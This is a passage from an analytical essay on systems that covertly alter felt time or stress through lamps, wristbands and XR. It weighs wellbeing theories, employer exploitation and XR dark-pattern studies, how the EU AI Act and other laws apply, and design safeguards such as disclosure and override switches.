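If the lamp does no harm to health and the worker misses no useful signal, whether it makes the worker's life better depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually divide the answers into three groups, following Derek Parfit. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists think it goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

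Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument against hedonism. Nozick imagines a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank would feel exactly as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to live in contact with a reality that people didn't make. If they are right to refuse, something matters besides how life feels.

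The refusal may partly reflect a preference for the life people already have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the story and asked students to imagine learning that their present life was the simulation. When they were told nothing about their real life, about half chose to stay plugged in. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, more of them should have wanted to leave. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Those who wanted to leave apparently cared about something besides their experiences, and those who stayed may have been thinking of the people they knew.

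Nozick's experience machine is a poor comparison for the lamp. The machine replaces everything a person does and gives them false beliefs. A worker under the lamp still makes real products and talks to real colleagues, and only the tedium changes. Someone who would never enter the machine could happily accept the lamp, much as they accept an anaesthetic at the dentist.

A closer comparison is the economist Amartya Sen's observation in the 1980s that people in very poor circumstances often learn to be content with little, so their contentment is weak evidence that they are well off. An experience-altering system could produce the same adjustment directly and much faster. If workers report being happier after the employer installs the lamp, they may well be happier, but their report doesn't show whether their pay, safety or prospects have improved. Desire theorists can say these things matter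 because workers want them, and objective-list theorists can say they matter because workers benefit from them. Hedonists have to say they matter only because they will affect how the workers feel later.

Hedonism also faces a puzzle about time. Suppose the lamp makes a dull hour feel like 51 minutes, a reduction of 15 per cent. It is unclear whether the worker has been bored for 60 minutes or 51. If clock time counts, the lamp helps only if it makes each minute less dull. If felt time counts, the lamp removes nine minutes of boredom, but it would also remove nine minutes from any hour the worker enjoyed.

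No experiment has shown an effect of this size over a working day. If one did occur, a 15 per cent reduction in felt time would come to 264 hours over a working year of 1,760 hours, and 10,560 hours over a forty-year career, or 660 waking days of sixteen hours each. A worker who hated every shift would be glad to lose that time, but one who quite liked the job would lose nearly two years of felt life and gain nothing. A system for making time pass quickly should therefore run only during bad stretches, and the user is in the best position to say which those are.

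### Whose interest the system serves

The same stimulus can serve the interests of very different people, so it helps to sort cases by whose interest decides what the system does, and to ask what would lead someone to switch it off.

| Interest served | Example | What would lead someone to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| The user's chosen goal | A student wears a slow wristband to stay calm in an exam | The student stops finding it useful |
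| The operator's view of the user's good | A hospital changes the lights so that patients' afternoons feel shorter | Staff decide that it no longer helps patients |
| The operator's profit | A virtual store makes visits feel shorter so that shoppers stay | It stops raising sales |
| An attacker's aim | Someone takes control of a headset to hurt the person wearing it | Somebody discovers the attack |

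The student will usually switch off a system that harms them. Hospital patients depend on the staff noticing the harm and caring about it, which the staff probably will if patients know enough to complain. The store has no such check. Its system may leave shoppers tired and short of money while still doing exactly what the company bought it for, and an attacker intends the harm.

Many real systems would serve both the user's interests and the operator's. A games company profits when players enjoy themselves, and a hospital may save on staff if its patients are calmer. This is harmless while the interests agree, so it is more useful to ask what the operator would do if they conflicted, for example if the setting patients liked best needed an extra nurse.

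### The production line worked through

The production line is the hardest of these cases, because an employer can move from one row of the table to another without changing the lamp. Suppose the lamp makes work feel 15 per cent shorter, and the workers know about it and like it. An eight-hour shift then feels 72 minutes shorter. If nothing else changes, the workers benefit from an easier day with the same hours and pay, and the employer may gain too if fewer people resign.

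Now suppose the employer notices that nobody seems tired of the work at the end of the day, and lengthens the shift until it feels as long as it used to:

8 hours / 0.85 = 9.41 hours, or about 9 hours 25 minutes

The workers now spend an extra 85 minutes at the bench, but the day feels as long as it did before the lamp. The employer gets the whole benefit of the lamp. Even if the workers receive overtime pay, they lose those 85 minutes with their families and strain their backs and eyes for nearly nine and a half hours.

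An employer could do the same thing without changing the length of the shift. It could run the line a little faster, or cut the afternoon break from twenty minutes to ten, if the lamp kept either change from feeling like a burden. Each step might be small enough that no one objected. Workers' feelings normally limit how far an employer can go, and the lamp would weaken that limit.

Whether the lamp eases the shift or hides its length therefore depends on what the employer can change afterwards. If a contract fixes the hours, the breaks and the pace of the line, and workers can check them against accurate clocks, most of the benefit should stay with the workers. If the employer can change these terms at will, it can take part of the benefit for itself through longer hours, shorter breaks or a faster line. An employer who only wanted to make the work more pleasant would have little reason to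 object to fixing the terms before installing the lamp.

### Drey and Rukzio's warning

Drey and Rukzio (2020), in *Discussing the Risks of Adaptive Virtual Environments for User Autonomy*, ask whether adaptive virtual environments bring more benefit to users, who get a better experience, or to the institutions that control what users see. They worry that individuals lose autonomy as institutions gain this power. Both of their examples involve systems that measure people without their noticing and adapt in response, though neither involves changing the sense of time.

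In the first example, an employee designs products in virtual reality. The software records the employee's hand, foot and head movements and where they look, and uses the work itself to assess abilities such as spatial reasoning. It reports the results to management, who may promote or demote the employee. It might also pick tasks that match the employee's present skills. The company would benefit because everyone would be doing work they were good at. But the employee would never get the harder tasks that teach new skills, and wouldn't know that anyone had held them back.

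A system that kept people comfortable could have the same effect. Learning is often frustrating, and a loop that treated every rise in stress as an error would steer people away from learning. The employee might feel absorbed and capable each day and find after five years that they had gained no new skills.

The second example concerns news and other personal content. Companies add data from adaptive games to their user profiles, then give each person only material that suits them. In the imagined future, independent newspapers go bankrupt because people prefer the personalised version, and companies and governments end up controlling public opinion, so gradually that nobody notices.

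Drey and Rukzio call both examples worst cases and acknowledge that laws exist to protect people from permanent monitoring. Their short position paper has no data, so it can't show that either future is likely. The first example is much easier to believe than the second, because it needs only one employer and existing equipment, while the second needs a whole society to lose its other sources of information. They ask only that researchers who propose adaptive systems also discuss how others could abuse them.

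### Deceptive design on sale and in the laboratory

Deceptive designs, or "dark patterns", lead users into choices they didn't mean to make, usually to benefit someone else. Todhri and Knierim (2024), in *From Immersion to Manipulation*, tried 80 free mixed-reality applications, 20 from each of four app stores, and found hidden costs, misleading information, camouflaged buttons and subscriptions that were hard to cancel. The most common trick was advertising disguised as ordinary content. The results are preliminary and include no counts, and free applications probably depend more on advertising than paid ones do.

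In *Computer-based Deceptive Game Design in Commercial Virtual Reality Games* (Hadan, Zhang-Kennedy and Nacke, 2024), one researcher kept a diary while playing three games and compared the entries with a list of 71 deceptive designs. The researcher found 15 of them in *Beat Saber*, a virtual reality rhythm game; 5 in *Moss: Book II*, a virtual reality puzzle game; and 17 in *Overwatch 2*, an ordinary computer game. None of the three games contained designs from the "distortion" category. The virtual reality games mostly used tricks that players would already know from games played on a screen. Hadan and colleagues also note that headset batteries run down too quickly for some of the usual methods of keeping people playing. Because the study records one expert's experience of three games, its counts are weak evidence about games in general.

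Laboratory studies have tried methods that depend more on the medium. In *The Dark Side of Augmented Reality* (2023), 15 people looked for the way out of a virtual maze that stood in for a street seen through augmented reality glasses. Along the way they were asked for personal details, such as their phone number or student grades, with the key words hidden by glare or a street lamp. They agreed to 71.1 per cent of the requests. *Mind Games!* cites this experiment as evidence that such interference made more people agree. The experiment can't show that, because nobody answered the same requests with the words in plain view. People who were racing to finish might have agreed just as often if they could read the whole request.

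A second part of the experiment did include a comparison. The handheld controllers vibrated when a notice appeared, sometimes on the same side as the notice and sometimes on the opposite side. People found significantly fewer notices when the vibration came from the opposite side, and 13 of the 15 stopped to look around when they felt it. One said they moved towards the vibration unconsciously. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a buzz in one hand could plausibly draw attention away from something on the other side.

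### Four deceptive designs on a city street

*Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* measured how people react to deceptive designs in mixed reality. Its 74 participants, recruited online in the United States, each watched 13 two-minute videos of a walk through a German city, as if through mixed-reality glasses. One video showed only directions, the weather and facts about the surroundings. The other twelve added one of four deceptive designs to a restaurant, a pair of shoes or a passer-by:

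- Emotional manipulation included hearts around a woman with the words "She likes you".
- Forced registration hid something, such as a person's face, until the viewer paid or subscribed.
- Hidden information included shoes that went into the viewer's shopping basket without permission.
- Urgency used countdown timers and warnings about a last chance to buy.

All twelve videos did worse than the plain one on every measure. People rated their comfort at 3.59 out of 5 with the plain video and significantly lower with each of the others. Their intention to use such glasses fell from 4.67 out of 7 to between 3.14 and 3.64, depending on the design. They also felt more resistance, the reaction people have when something threatens their freedom to choose. They especially disliked hidden faces and the shoes in the basket.

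The experiment measured what people thought of the designs, not whether the designs worked. Nobody wore a headset or could spend money. The plain video also had less on the screen, so some of the discomfort may have come from clutter. A version with an extra but honest sign over the restaurant would have helped to show how much of it did.

The results do suggest that people dislike manipulation when they can see it. Flattery was a partial exception, since the hearts provoked less resistance than a hidden face, and the researchers suggest that this could make flattery more dangerous. A covert change to how time feels might provoke no resistance, because people would not notice anything to object to. The company in the virtual store would then avoid the annoyance that makes customers leave.

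### Harms that experts have imagined

*Deceived by Immersion* (2025), a review of research on deceptive design in XR, reports that most studies "were based on hypothetical scenarios of potential future problems". Such studies can identify harms to watch for, but the number of scenarios they describe doesn't show how common or likely those harms are.

For *What makes XR dark?*, Krauss, Saeghe and colleagues (2024) held ten workshops in which 20 experts on XR and deceptive design invented 42 scenarios. The scenarios contained 39 deceptive designs that researchers already knew and 10 new ones. The experts also gave ten examples of how features of XR might make a deceptive design more effective, and judged how likely and how severe each scenario was. Most of the designs were already known, which fits what researchers have found in the app stores. But the experts had studied those designs for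 years, so they would be expected to think of them first.

Advertising is the most likely commercial use of such methods. *Mind Games!* lists five kinds of manipulation, which come from *Identifying Manipulative Advertising Techniques in XR Through Scenario Construction* (Mhaidli and Schaub, 2021). That paper presents seven scenarios based on existing technology and advertising. In one, a furniture company's preview makes a sofa look brighter than it is. In another, a man's glasses detect that he is hungry and direct him past a fast-food restaurant. He believes he is just following directions, and he eats there more and more often.

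The hungry man's glasses are close to a closed-loop system, since they measure his state and time their actions to it. But they don't need to change how he feels, only to detect when he is easiest to influence. A company could therefore misuse the sensors in a calming device even if the calming itself were harmless.

Mhaidli and Schaub say that little is known about whether their scenarios will come true or how they would affect people. Even the evidence that XR advertising sells more is mixed. They cite one study in which virtual reality advertisements worked better than ordinary video at first, but people's intention to buy dropped considerably over time. In another, flat banner advertisements did better inside a virtual world than on a computer screen. An advertiser might not pay for sensors to gain only a brief advantage, though sensors that came with the headset would cost it nothing.

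The most serious harms in this research are physical. Tseng and colleagues ran two workshops, each with four researchers or designers, on how someone might misuse perceptual manipulations. The eight participants invented 19 scenarios, including falls, collisions and fights with bystanders. In seven of the scenarios, the attacker steered the user's movements. The participants imagined technology ten to twenty years ahead, and the workshops could not show how likely the attacks were.

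To show that the danger was more than speculative, Tseng and colleagues adapted two published techniques into small demonstrations that could make a user stumble or bump into their own equipment. They never tested these on volunteers, because someone might have been hurt. The demonstrations are good evidence that a programmer could build such a system, but they don't show how often it would work or whether anyone has tried it.

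The workshop participants also considered whom the victim would blame. Someone whom a program had steered into a wall might feel that they had chosen every step, and blame their own clumsiness. Accident reports might record any such attacks as ordinary falls, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

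## What the law forbids

Someone who used a headset to steer a person into a wall would probably break ordinary laws against causing injury. It is less clear which laws apply to a company that makes forty minutes in its virtual store feel like twenty. In the European Union, the most relevant law is the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Article 5(1)(a) bans some forms of harmful manipulation, and Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. Both bans have applied since February 2025. The fine for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

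The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest explanation of the bans. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission recommends reading the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

### Which systems the Act covers

Both bans apply only to AI systems. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the Act's articles, excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover the wristband that Lee and colleagues tested, which set its rhythm by multiplying the wearer's heart rate by 0.7, or a wall clock that runs slow. It probably would cover a program that had learned from data how to recognise a bored worker.

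The Act also exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, which should cover ChronoPilot's experiments. The same system would lose the exemption if a company sold it to factories.

### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

An AI system falls under Article 5(1)(a) only if all of the following are true:

1. It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
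2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
3. This happens because the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result is significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to be.

The Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques and intended distortion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament's amendments led to a wider ban. The ban now also includes manipulative and deceptive techniques, and unintended distortion.

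The Commission gives seven examples of subliminal techniques. Most are familiar, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, or speech hidden under other sounds. One is a physical sensation too subtle to perceive consciously. This might cover a wristband that produces a very faint sensation, but not Doppel, whose wearers could feel it. The last is "temporal manipulation", in which an AI system may "alter the perception of time in user interactions", influencing people's behaviour and causing impatience and dependence.

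The central technique of ChronoPilot and VirtualTimes fits that entry, so it counts as subliminal in the Commission's view. It is illegal only if it also meets the other conditions. The effects mentioned in the entry also don't match these projects well, since they mostly aim to make people less impatient.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. The Commission's examples include background sounds or images that alter people's moods, such as by making them more anxious, until they behave in ways that seriously harm them. No human has to intend the manipulation. If a virtual store's software learned by trial and error that speeding up the virtual sun kept shoppers inside, the store couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody had programmed the software to do this.

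Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. An AI system that ran a false clock would be using a deceptive technique, as would an AI wristband whose supplier told wearers that its taps were their own pulse.

### What "subliminal" means

Scientists normally use "subliminal" for stimuli too weak or brief for conscious perception. Juan Pablo Bermúdez, Rune Nyrup and colleagues argued in 2023 that the draft Act needed a definition, and that this narrow one would miss most of the influence lawmakers were worried about. It would not cover a store's sun that shoppers can see, even if they have no idea how it affects them. Bermúdez and colleagues proposed a broader definition, under which a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of any of three things: the attempt to influence them, how it works, or how it affects their decisions, values or beliefs.

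The Act still contains no definition, but the Commission's guidelines use almost the same three-part test. The test fits covert modulation well. A worker who can see a pulsing lamp but doesn't know it makes the hour feel shorter is unaware of how the influence works. The test does not directly address purpose, so it is less clear whether it covers workers who understand how the lamp affects them but wrongly think the employer installed it for their comfort.

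Under the broad definition, much ordinary marketing would count as subliminal, because few people know exactly how music or packaging affects what they buy. The other conditions would then have to separate the harmful cases from the rest. The Future of Privacy Forum also thinks that influence on a person's values and opinions is a highly subjective test that may be difficult to apply. A court that followed the Commission's advice to read the ban narrowly might reject part of the Commission's own definition.

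Whether a technique is subliminal matters less than it did in the first draft of the law. If a court decided that a visible lamp wasn't subliminal, a regulator could still argue that it was purposefully manipulative.

### Knowing about a technique but not resisting it

Recital 29 says virtual reality and brain-machine interfaces could make such manipulation easier because they give more control over the stimuli a person receives. It also covers people who know about a technique but can't control or resist it, so telling users what the system does may not exempt an operator from the ban.

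A shopper who knows that the virtual sun runs fast can still set an alarm and leave on time. Article 5(1)(a) is about behaviour, so that shopper has probably resisted in the relevant sense, even if the visit still feels short. Someone who knew about the sun and stayed for hours anyway, day after day, would better fit the recital's description.

Openness still counts in an operator's favour. In the Commission's view, a language-learning program that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster isn't manipulative if it operates transparently and users freely consent.

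### The altered decision

Article 5(1)(a) doesn't cover a system that changes only how something feels. If a system makes a patient's afternoon seem shorter but the patient does nothing differently, it hasn't distorted any behaviour. The hidden-influence account of manipulation also requires an effect on decisions.

Where a decision does change, secrecy strengthens the case against the operator. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. A worker who accepts overtime without knowing that a lamp has made the day feel shorter is unaware of how the system may have affected that choice.

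Regulators need only show, from the circumstances and existing scientific knowledge, that the system can change someone's decision, not that it has already done so. They normally consider its effect on an average member of the group concerned, but may look at particular people if the influence is highly personalised, as it would be in a closed loop.

The known effects on subjective time are mostly small and short-lived, which would often help the operator. A company could reasonably argue that a 10 per cent change in how long a visit feels doesn't "appreciably impair" anyone's judgment. This would be harder to argue if the company had advertised the system to shopkeepers as a way to lengthen visits.

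### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, the Commission suggests considering:

- how severe and intense it is
- whether it accumulates or combines with other harms
- how many people it affects
- how vulnerable they are
- how long it lasts, and whether it is reversible.

Injuries, deaths and serious damage to health would qualify. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally wouldn't, though the Commission would give them more weight if they affected children.

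This threshold leaves a lot of manipulation lawful. Suppose a virtual store's fast-moving sun leads each of 100,000 shoppers to spend an extra €30. The company gains €3 million, but no shopper has lost much. The number of victims is relevant, but the Commission also says the effect on each individual must be material and significant, so the store would probably not break Article 5(1)(a).

It is also unclear whether lost time counts as a harm under the Act. In 2022 Matija Franklin and colleagues argued that the Act should recognise harm to people's time and autonomy as well as to their bodies and minds. Recital 29 of the final Act lists physical health, psychological health and financial interests. The list begins with "in particular", so a court could add time to it, but nothing in the guidelines encourages that.

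The harm must also come from the distorted behaviour. If a flickering lamp gave workers migraines, the light would have harmed them, not a bad decision, so Article 5(1)(a) wouldn't apply. Laws on product safety and health at work would cover the migraines. A system that secretly made someone's days feel longer could cause months of misery and fall outside the ban for the same reason.

### Therapeutic and beneficial uses

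The Commission accepts that AI systems may use subliminal techniques in treating mental illness or in physical rehabilitation. The treatment must follow the law and medical standards, and the patient or a legal representative must give explicit consent. A hospital could therefore use covert modulation as therapy on a patient who had agreed to it.

In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The Commission says the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The example doesn't mention consent, so an operator could secretly influence people without breaking Article 5(1)(a), provided that the influence really was for their good. Many ethicists would object to this as paternalism, but the article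 limits harm and leaves most paternalism to other laws.

The same reasoning exempts an online music service that infers listeners' moods and picks songs to match, as long as it avoids giving them too much depressing music. The Commission sees no significant harm in such a service, even though it is close to a closed-loop system for altering experience because it measures a listener's mood, chooses a song and presumably measures again.

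### Inferring emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) is much stricter, because it applies even without manipulation, an altered decision or harm. It covers the measuring half of a closed loop, banning AI systems that infer the emotions of people at work or in education from their biometric data, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban exists because such systems are unreliable and because workers and students are in a weak position to refuse them. Consent isn't an exception, so an employer can't make such a system lawful by getting every worker to sign a form.

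Biometric data here means data from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission includes heartbeats, eye movements and EEG, which are among the signals experience-altering systems most often use. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that this definition conflicts with the one in EU data protection law, under which data is biometric only if it allows or confirms the unique identification of a person. Recital 14 of the AI Act says the two definitions should be read together. If a court adopted the narrower meaning, a wristband whose pulse readings couldn't identify the wearer might fall outside the ban.

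Whether the ban covers a system also depends on what counts as an emotion. Recital 18 lists examples such as happiness, anger and excitement, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The guidelines help with some of the states that matter here:

| What the system infers | Is it an emotion under the ban? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Boredom | Yes | Measuring employees' boredom is one of the Commission's examples of a banned use |
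| Anxiety | Yes | The Commission gives examples from both work and online exams |
| Stress | Probably | The Commission rules out general monitoring of stress at work |
| Interest or attention | Probably | The Commission gives the example of a school that monitors its students |
| Fatigue or pain | No | Recital 18 treats them as physical states |
| A misjudged interval | Probably not | It is an error of judgment, which neither the Act nor the guidelines mention |
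| A feeling that time is dragging | Unclear | It isn't on any list, but it is very close to boredom |

A system that only estimated whether someone had judged six seconds to be four and a half might therefore be lawful in a factory. In practice, it would be difficult to keep such a system from inferring emotions. ChronoPilot's loop checked for understimulation and overstimulation, which are roughly boredom and stress. The Commission warns that operators can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude", and it would probably take the same view of calling a boredom detector a "time perception" system.

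The Future of Privacy Forum finds the boundaries unclear in other ways. The Act doesn't distinguish moods from emotions, and tiredness can look like sadness. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, which might include a timing system whose readings happen to reveal who is bored.

Recital 18's exclusion of fatigue is meant for systems that detect tired pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. But an employer could use the same measurement to trigger a stimulus that makes a tired worker feel fresh. Article 5(1)(f) wouldn't prevent this, though Article 5(1)(a) might if the worker stayed on the job because of the stimulus and was likely to be badly injured as a result.

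### Why wellbeing is not a medical reason

ChronoPilot's members describe its purpose as improving wellbeing, which the Commission explicitly says is not a medical reason. The therapeutic exception is for certified medical devices. It doesn't cover workplace systems that monitor general wellbeing, motivation or job satisfaction, or even those meant to detect burnout or depression among staff.

The safety exception is nearly as narrow. An employer may measure boredom or stress if a lapse in concentration would be dangerous, such as when workers handle hazardous chemicals. The measuring must be strictly necessary and limited in how long it lasts and whom it covers, and the employer can't use the data for anything else, such as judging performance. The exception might cover a worker at a dangerous press, but it wouldn't cover someone who is just bored with assembling boxes.

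Together, these rules would prevent a European factory from using the main system that ChronoPilot simulated, at least if AI inferred workers' boredom or stress from their bodies. They would still allow the factory to run the same lights and sounds on a fixed programme. Workers may lose little from this restriction, because stimuli that didn't adapt to a person's state did about as well as adaptive ones in several of the experiments that compared them.

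### The four cases under both rules

| Case | Harmful manipulation (Article 5(1)(a)) | Inferring emotions (Article 5(1)(f)) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patient | Probably lawful | Doesn't apply to patients |
| Production-line worker | Lawful unless it leads to a seriously harmful decision | Unlawful if AI infers boredom or stress from the worker's body |
| Student with a wristband | Probably lawful | Unlawful if the school's AI infers anxiety |
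| Shopper in a virtual store | Manipulative, but probably lawful because each loss is small | Doesn't apply to shoppers |

A hospital is a workplace for nurses but not for patients, so the ban on inferring emotions doesn't protect patients. Making an afternoon seem shorter is also unlikely to cause harm, though that could change if the system made patients slower to call for help. Article 5(1)(b), a related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, might then apply to patients with dementia, since it covers disability and doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision.

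The law protects workers well against being measured but gives them little protection against the lamp itself. If a lamp made a shift feel 15 per cent shorter and the employer lengthened the day to match, the worker would work about 47 hours over five days. EU law limits the average working week to 48 hours, so the employer could legally take almost all of the benefit. To prevent this, workers would have to rely on their contracts, unions or national law. The AI Act allows member states to protect workers more strongly, and the Commission notes that EU employment law requires employers to consult workers or their representatives before introducing this kind of technology.

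The student's case shows that the law can differ greatly from ethical judgment. Telling a student that the taps are their own pulse is a lie, but it is unlikely to lead a calm student to make a harmful decision, so it is probably lawful under the Act. A school that used an AI system to detect the student's anxiety would break Article 5(1)(f) even if it told the complete truth about the system. A student who chose to buy the same device for private use would not. The Commission draws this distinction for a language-learning application that reads emotions, which is lawful for someone studying alone but banned if a school requires it.

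The Commission regards conduct like the virtual store's as manipulation. One of its examples is a seller that secretly infers customers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. But where there is no significant harm, the shopper's best protection is consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they otherwise wouldn't have. The Court of Justice held in 2013 that such decisions include the decision to enter a shop. Deciding to stay in one could reasonably count too.

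### Changes by the end of 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in June 2026 but left both of these bans in place. The European Commission's summary page, *AI Act*, now lists nine prohibited practices. The ninth concerns sexual images made without consent and material showing child abuse, and has applied since 2 December, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It does not address systems that alter how time or stress feels.

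The same amendments make a more important change by delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, so suppliers and operators must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Council of the EU's announcement of the amendments, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The hospital and the store therefore have sixteen more months before the rules apply to them.

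Article 50(3) separately requires operators of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them, and the Council doesn't list this duty among the rules it postponed. An operator therefore couldn't hide that a system was reading people's emotions, but might still be able to hide what the system did with the readings.

Enforcement has begun, at least in Denmark, where the country's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Data protection authorities acted earlier. In the Budapest Bank case of 2022, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes, the Hungarian authority ordered the bank to stop using AI to analyse emotions in recordings of its calls, and stressed that employees are vulnerable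 because they are subordinate to the bank.

A new directive on platform work should help some workers more than the AI Act does. It forbids digital labour platforms, such as delivery apps, from processing personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. "Psychological state" is broader than "emotion" and could well include a courier's sense of how fast the day is going. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

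### Laws on neural data

Several governments have made special rules for neural data, which is information recorded from the nervous system. Colorado and California both added it to their privacy laws in 2024 as a type of sensitive data. California's definition covers measurements of the brain and other nerves but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. It would include an EEG recording of a shopper, but not a guess about the shopper's mental state based on a camera image. Colorado's privacy law doesn't cover people acting as employees, so it wouldn't protect someone working on a production line.

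These laws restrict what an operator can collect and use, but they don't cover a stimulus that works without neural data, such as a lamp on a timer or a replayed field of stars. Chile's constitution goes further in principle. Since 2021 it has required technology to respect people's mental integrity and called for special protection of brain activity and the information it yields. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of EEG headsets, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used one. That case was also about data, and it left open whether changing how an hour feels could violate someone's mental integrity.

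UNESCO's member states came closest to addressing the alteration itself in November 2025, when they adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They warned against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity, insisted on explicit consent, advised against non-therapeutic use on children, and called for better regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. The recommendation isn't binding, so a worker or shopper could rely on it in court only where a government had turned it into law.

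## Design safeguards

Much covert modulation is legal, so protecting users depends largely on how designers build it. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed many safeguards but have tested few of them on users. In the table, "no" means there is no known test on a system that changes how time or stress feels.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Tested on users? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before, during and after use | Agreeing to a change without understanding it | In part: an openly explained vibration lowered heart rate, but nobody compared it with a secret one |
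| Visible sign that modulation is active | Not knowing, or forgetting, that the system is on | For camera lights, but not for modulation |
| Goal chosen by the user | A system that serves someone else | Not directly: one experiment varied people's control over instructions |
| Override | Being unable to stop | No, though research volunteers can normally stop |
| Limits on strength and duration | Corrections that get out of hand, and overexposure | No |
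| True clock in view | False beliefs about the time | No |
| Log the user can read | Changes that the user never learns about | No |
| Body data kept on the device | Use of the readings against the person | No |
| Independent test against a sham | Measuring people for no benefit | Yes, in laboratory experiments |

### Transparent, adaptive and negotiable

Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, offers a design blueprint for AI assistance in extended reality. It starts from the idea that a headset filters what reaches the senses before the wearer has had a chance to interpret it. Piumsomboon therefore asks that any change to perception meet three conditions:

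- Transparency means that users know what the system is changing and why.
- Adaptivity means that support changes with the user's needs, and fades as they learn to manage without it.
- Negotiability means that users can inspect a change, refuse it and reverse it.

One of Piumsomboon's examples is Ad-Blocked Reality, a prototype that hides billboards from the wearer. It reportedly made people calmer and more focused, but it could also hide something they needed to see. Under the three conditions, wearers would know that software was hiding things and could restore them with a "show me what was removed" control.

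A system that hides a billboard can show it again. The nearest equivalent for a system that makes a patient's afternoon feel shorter is to stop the stimulus, so that the patient can compare afternoons with and without it. Adaptation also has to work differently, because a patient doesn't learn to find a ward less dull in the way that a trainee learns to manage with fewer hints. The system could still reduce the stimulus every few days, and leave it off if the patient noticed no difference.

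These conditions would make manipulation harder to hide and easier to escape, which is worth having, but Piumsomboon's claim that a system built this way is "structurally anti-manipulative" is too strong. A virtual store could announce that its sun runs fast and provide a button to slow it down, then still profit from shoppers who never press it. *Self++* is a blueprint, so it can't show how much difference the conditions would make in practice.

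### Choosing the goal

Piumsomboon cites an experiment in which augmented reality assistance reduced people's workload but also their sense of autonomy. In *Who is in Control?*, Yang, Sasikumar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people headsets that helped them solve interlocking wooden puzzles and stack boxes. Half pressed a button when they wanted the next step of a puzzle, and heard encouragement while moving boxes if they said they were tired. The other half received both the steps and the encouragement on a fixed schedule.

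People on the fixed schedule reported less mental workload in three of the four tasks, with no significant difference in performance. The loss of autonomy is less certain than Piumsomboon's summary suggests, because the group's combined autonomy scores were not significantly lower. They gave lower ratings on one question about the harder puzzle and another about the heavier boxes, but with five questions on each of four tasks, about one of the 20 comparisons would look significant by chance. The interviews are better evidence of a loss, since 10 of the 12 people on the schedule said they would have liked to control the pace of the puzzle instructions.

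The experiment is only indirect evidence about modulation, because it changed how people received help rather than how their work felt. But it suggests that control takes effort. A patient in pain may not want to adjust a lamp all afternoon, and a system that required repeated instructions could be as tiresome as the boredom it was meant to relieve.

A designer could let the patient choose a goal once and change it at any time. The choices might be "make the time pass faster", "help me stay calm" and "leave things as they are". This would prevent the hospital from quietly pursuing another goal, such as fewer calls for a nurse. It could still fail if the menu contained only goals that suited the hospital. It could also fail if patients just kept the default setting, so the safest default is "leave things as they are".

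### Turning it off

An override is most reliable as a physical switch that cuts power to the lamp or vibrating motor. A button on a screen works only if the software responds, and the software may be what has gone wrong. Users shouldn't have to give a reason for switching the system off, and doing so should also stop it from measuring them.

The switch stops the stimulus immediately, but after-effects like those of Bansal and colleagues' shooting game may take longer to fade, so users need to know what to avoid until they do. In a shared ward, one patient's switch doesn't control the light from the next bed, so each patient's light and sound should reach only that patient.

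### What to tell people, and when

A useful explanation before use can be very short. For example:

> This lamp changes slowly to make the afternoon seem to pass faster. It may do nothing for you, or make time drag. The clocks are always right. The switch by your hand turns the lamp off.

The explanation covers the stimulus, its purpose and the ways it might go wrong, without giving the times of individual changes. If a closed loop controls the lamp, the explanation also has to cover the sensors. It should include who benefits, since a patient might feel differently about the lamp after learning that the hospital hoped to save on staff costs.

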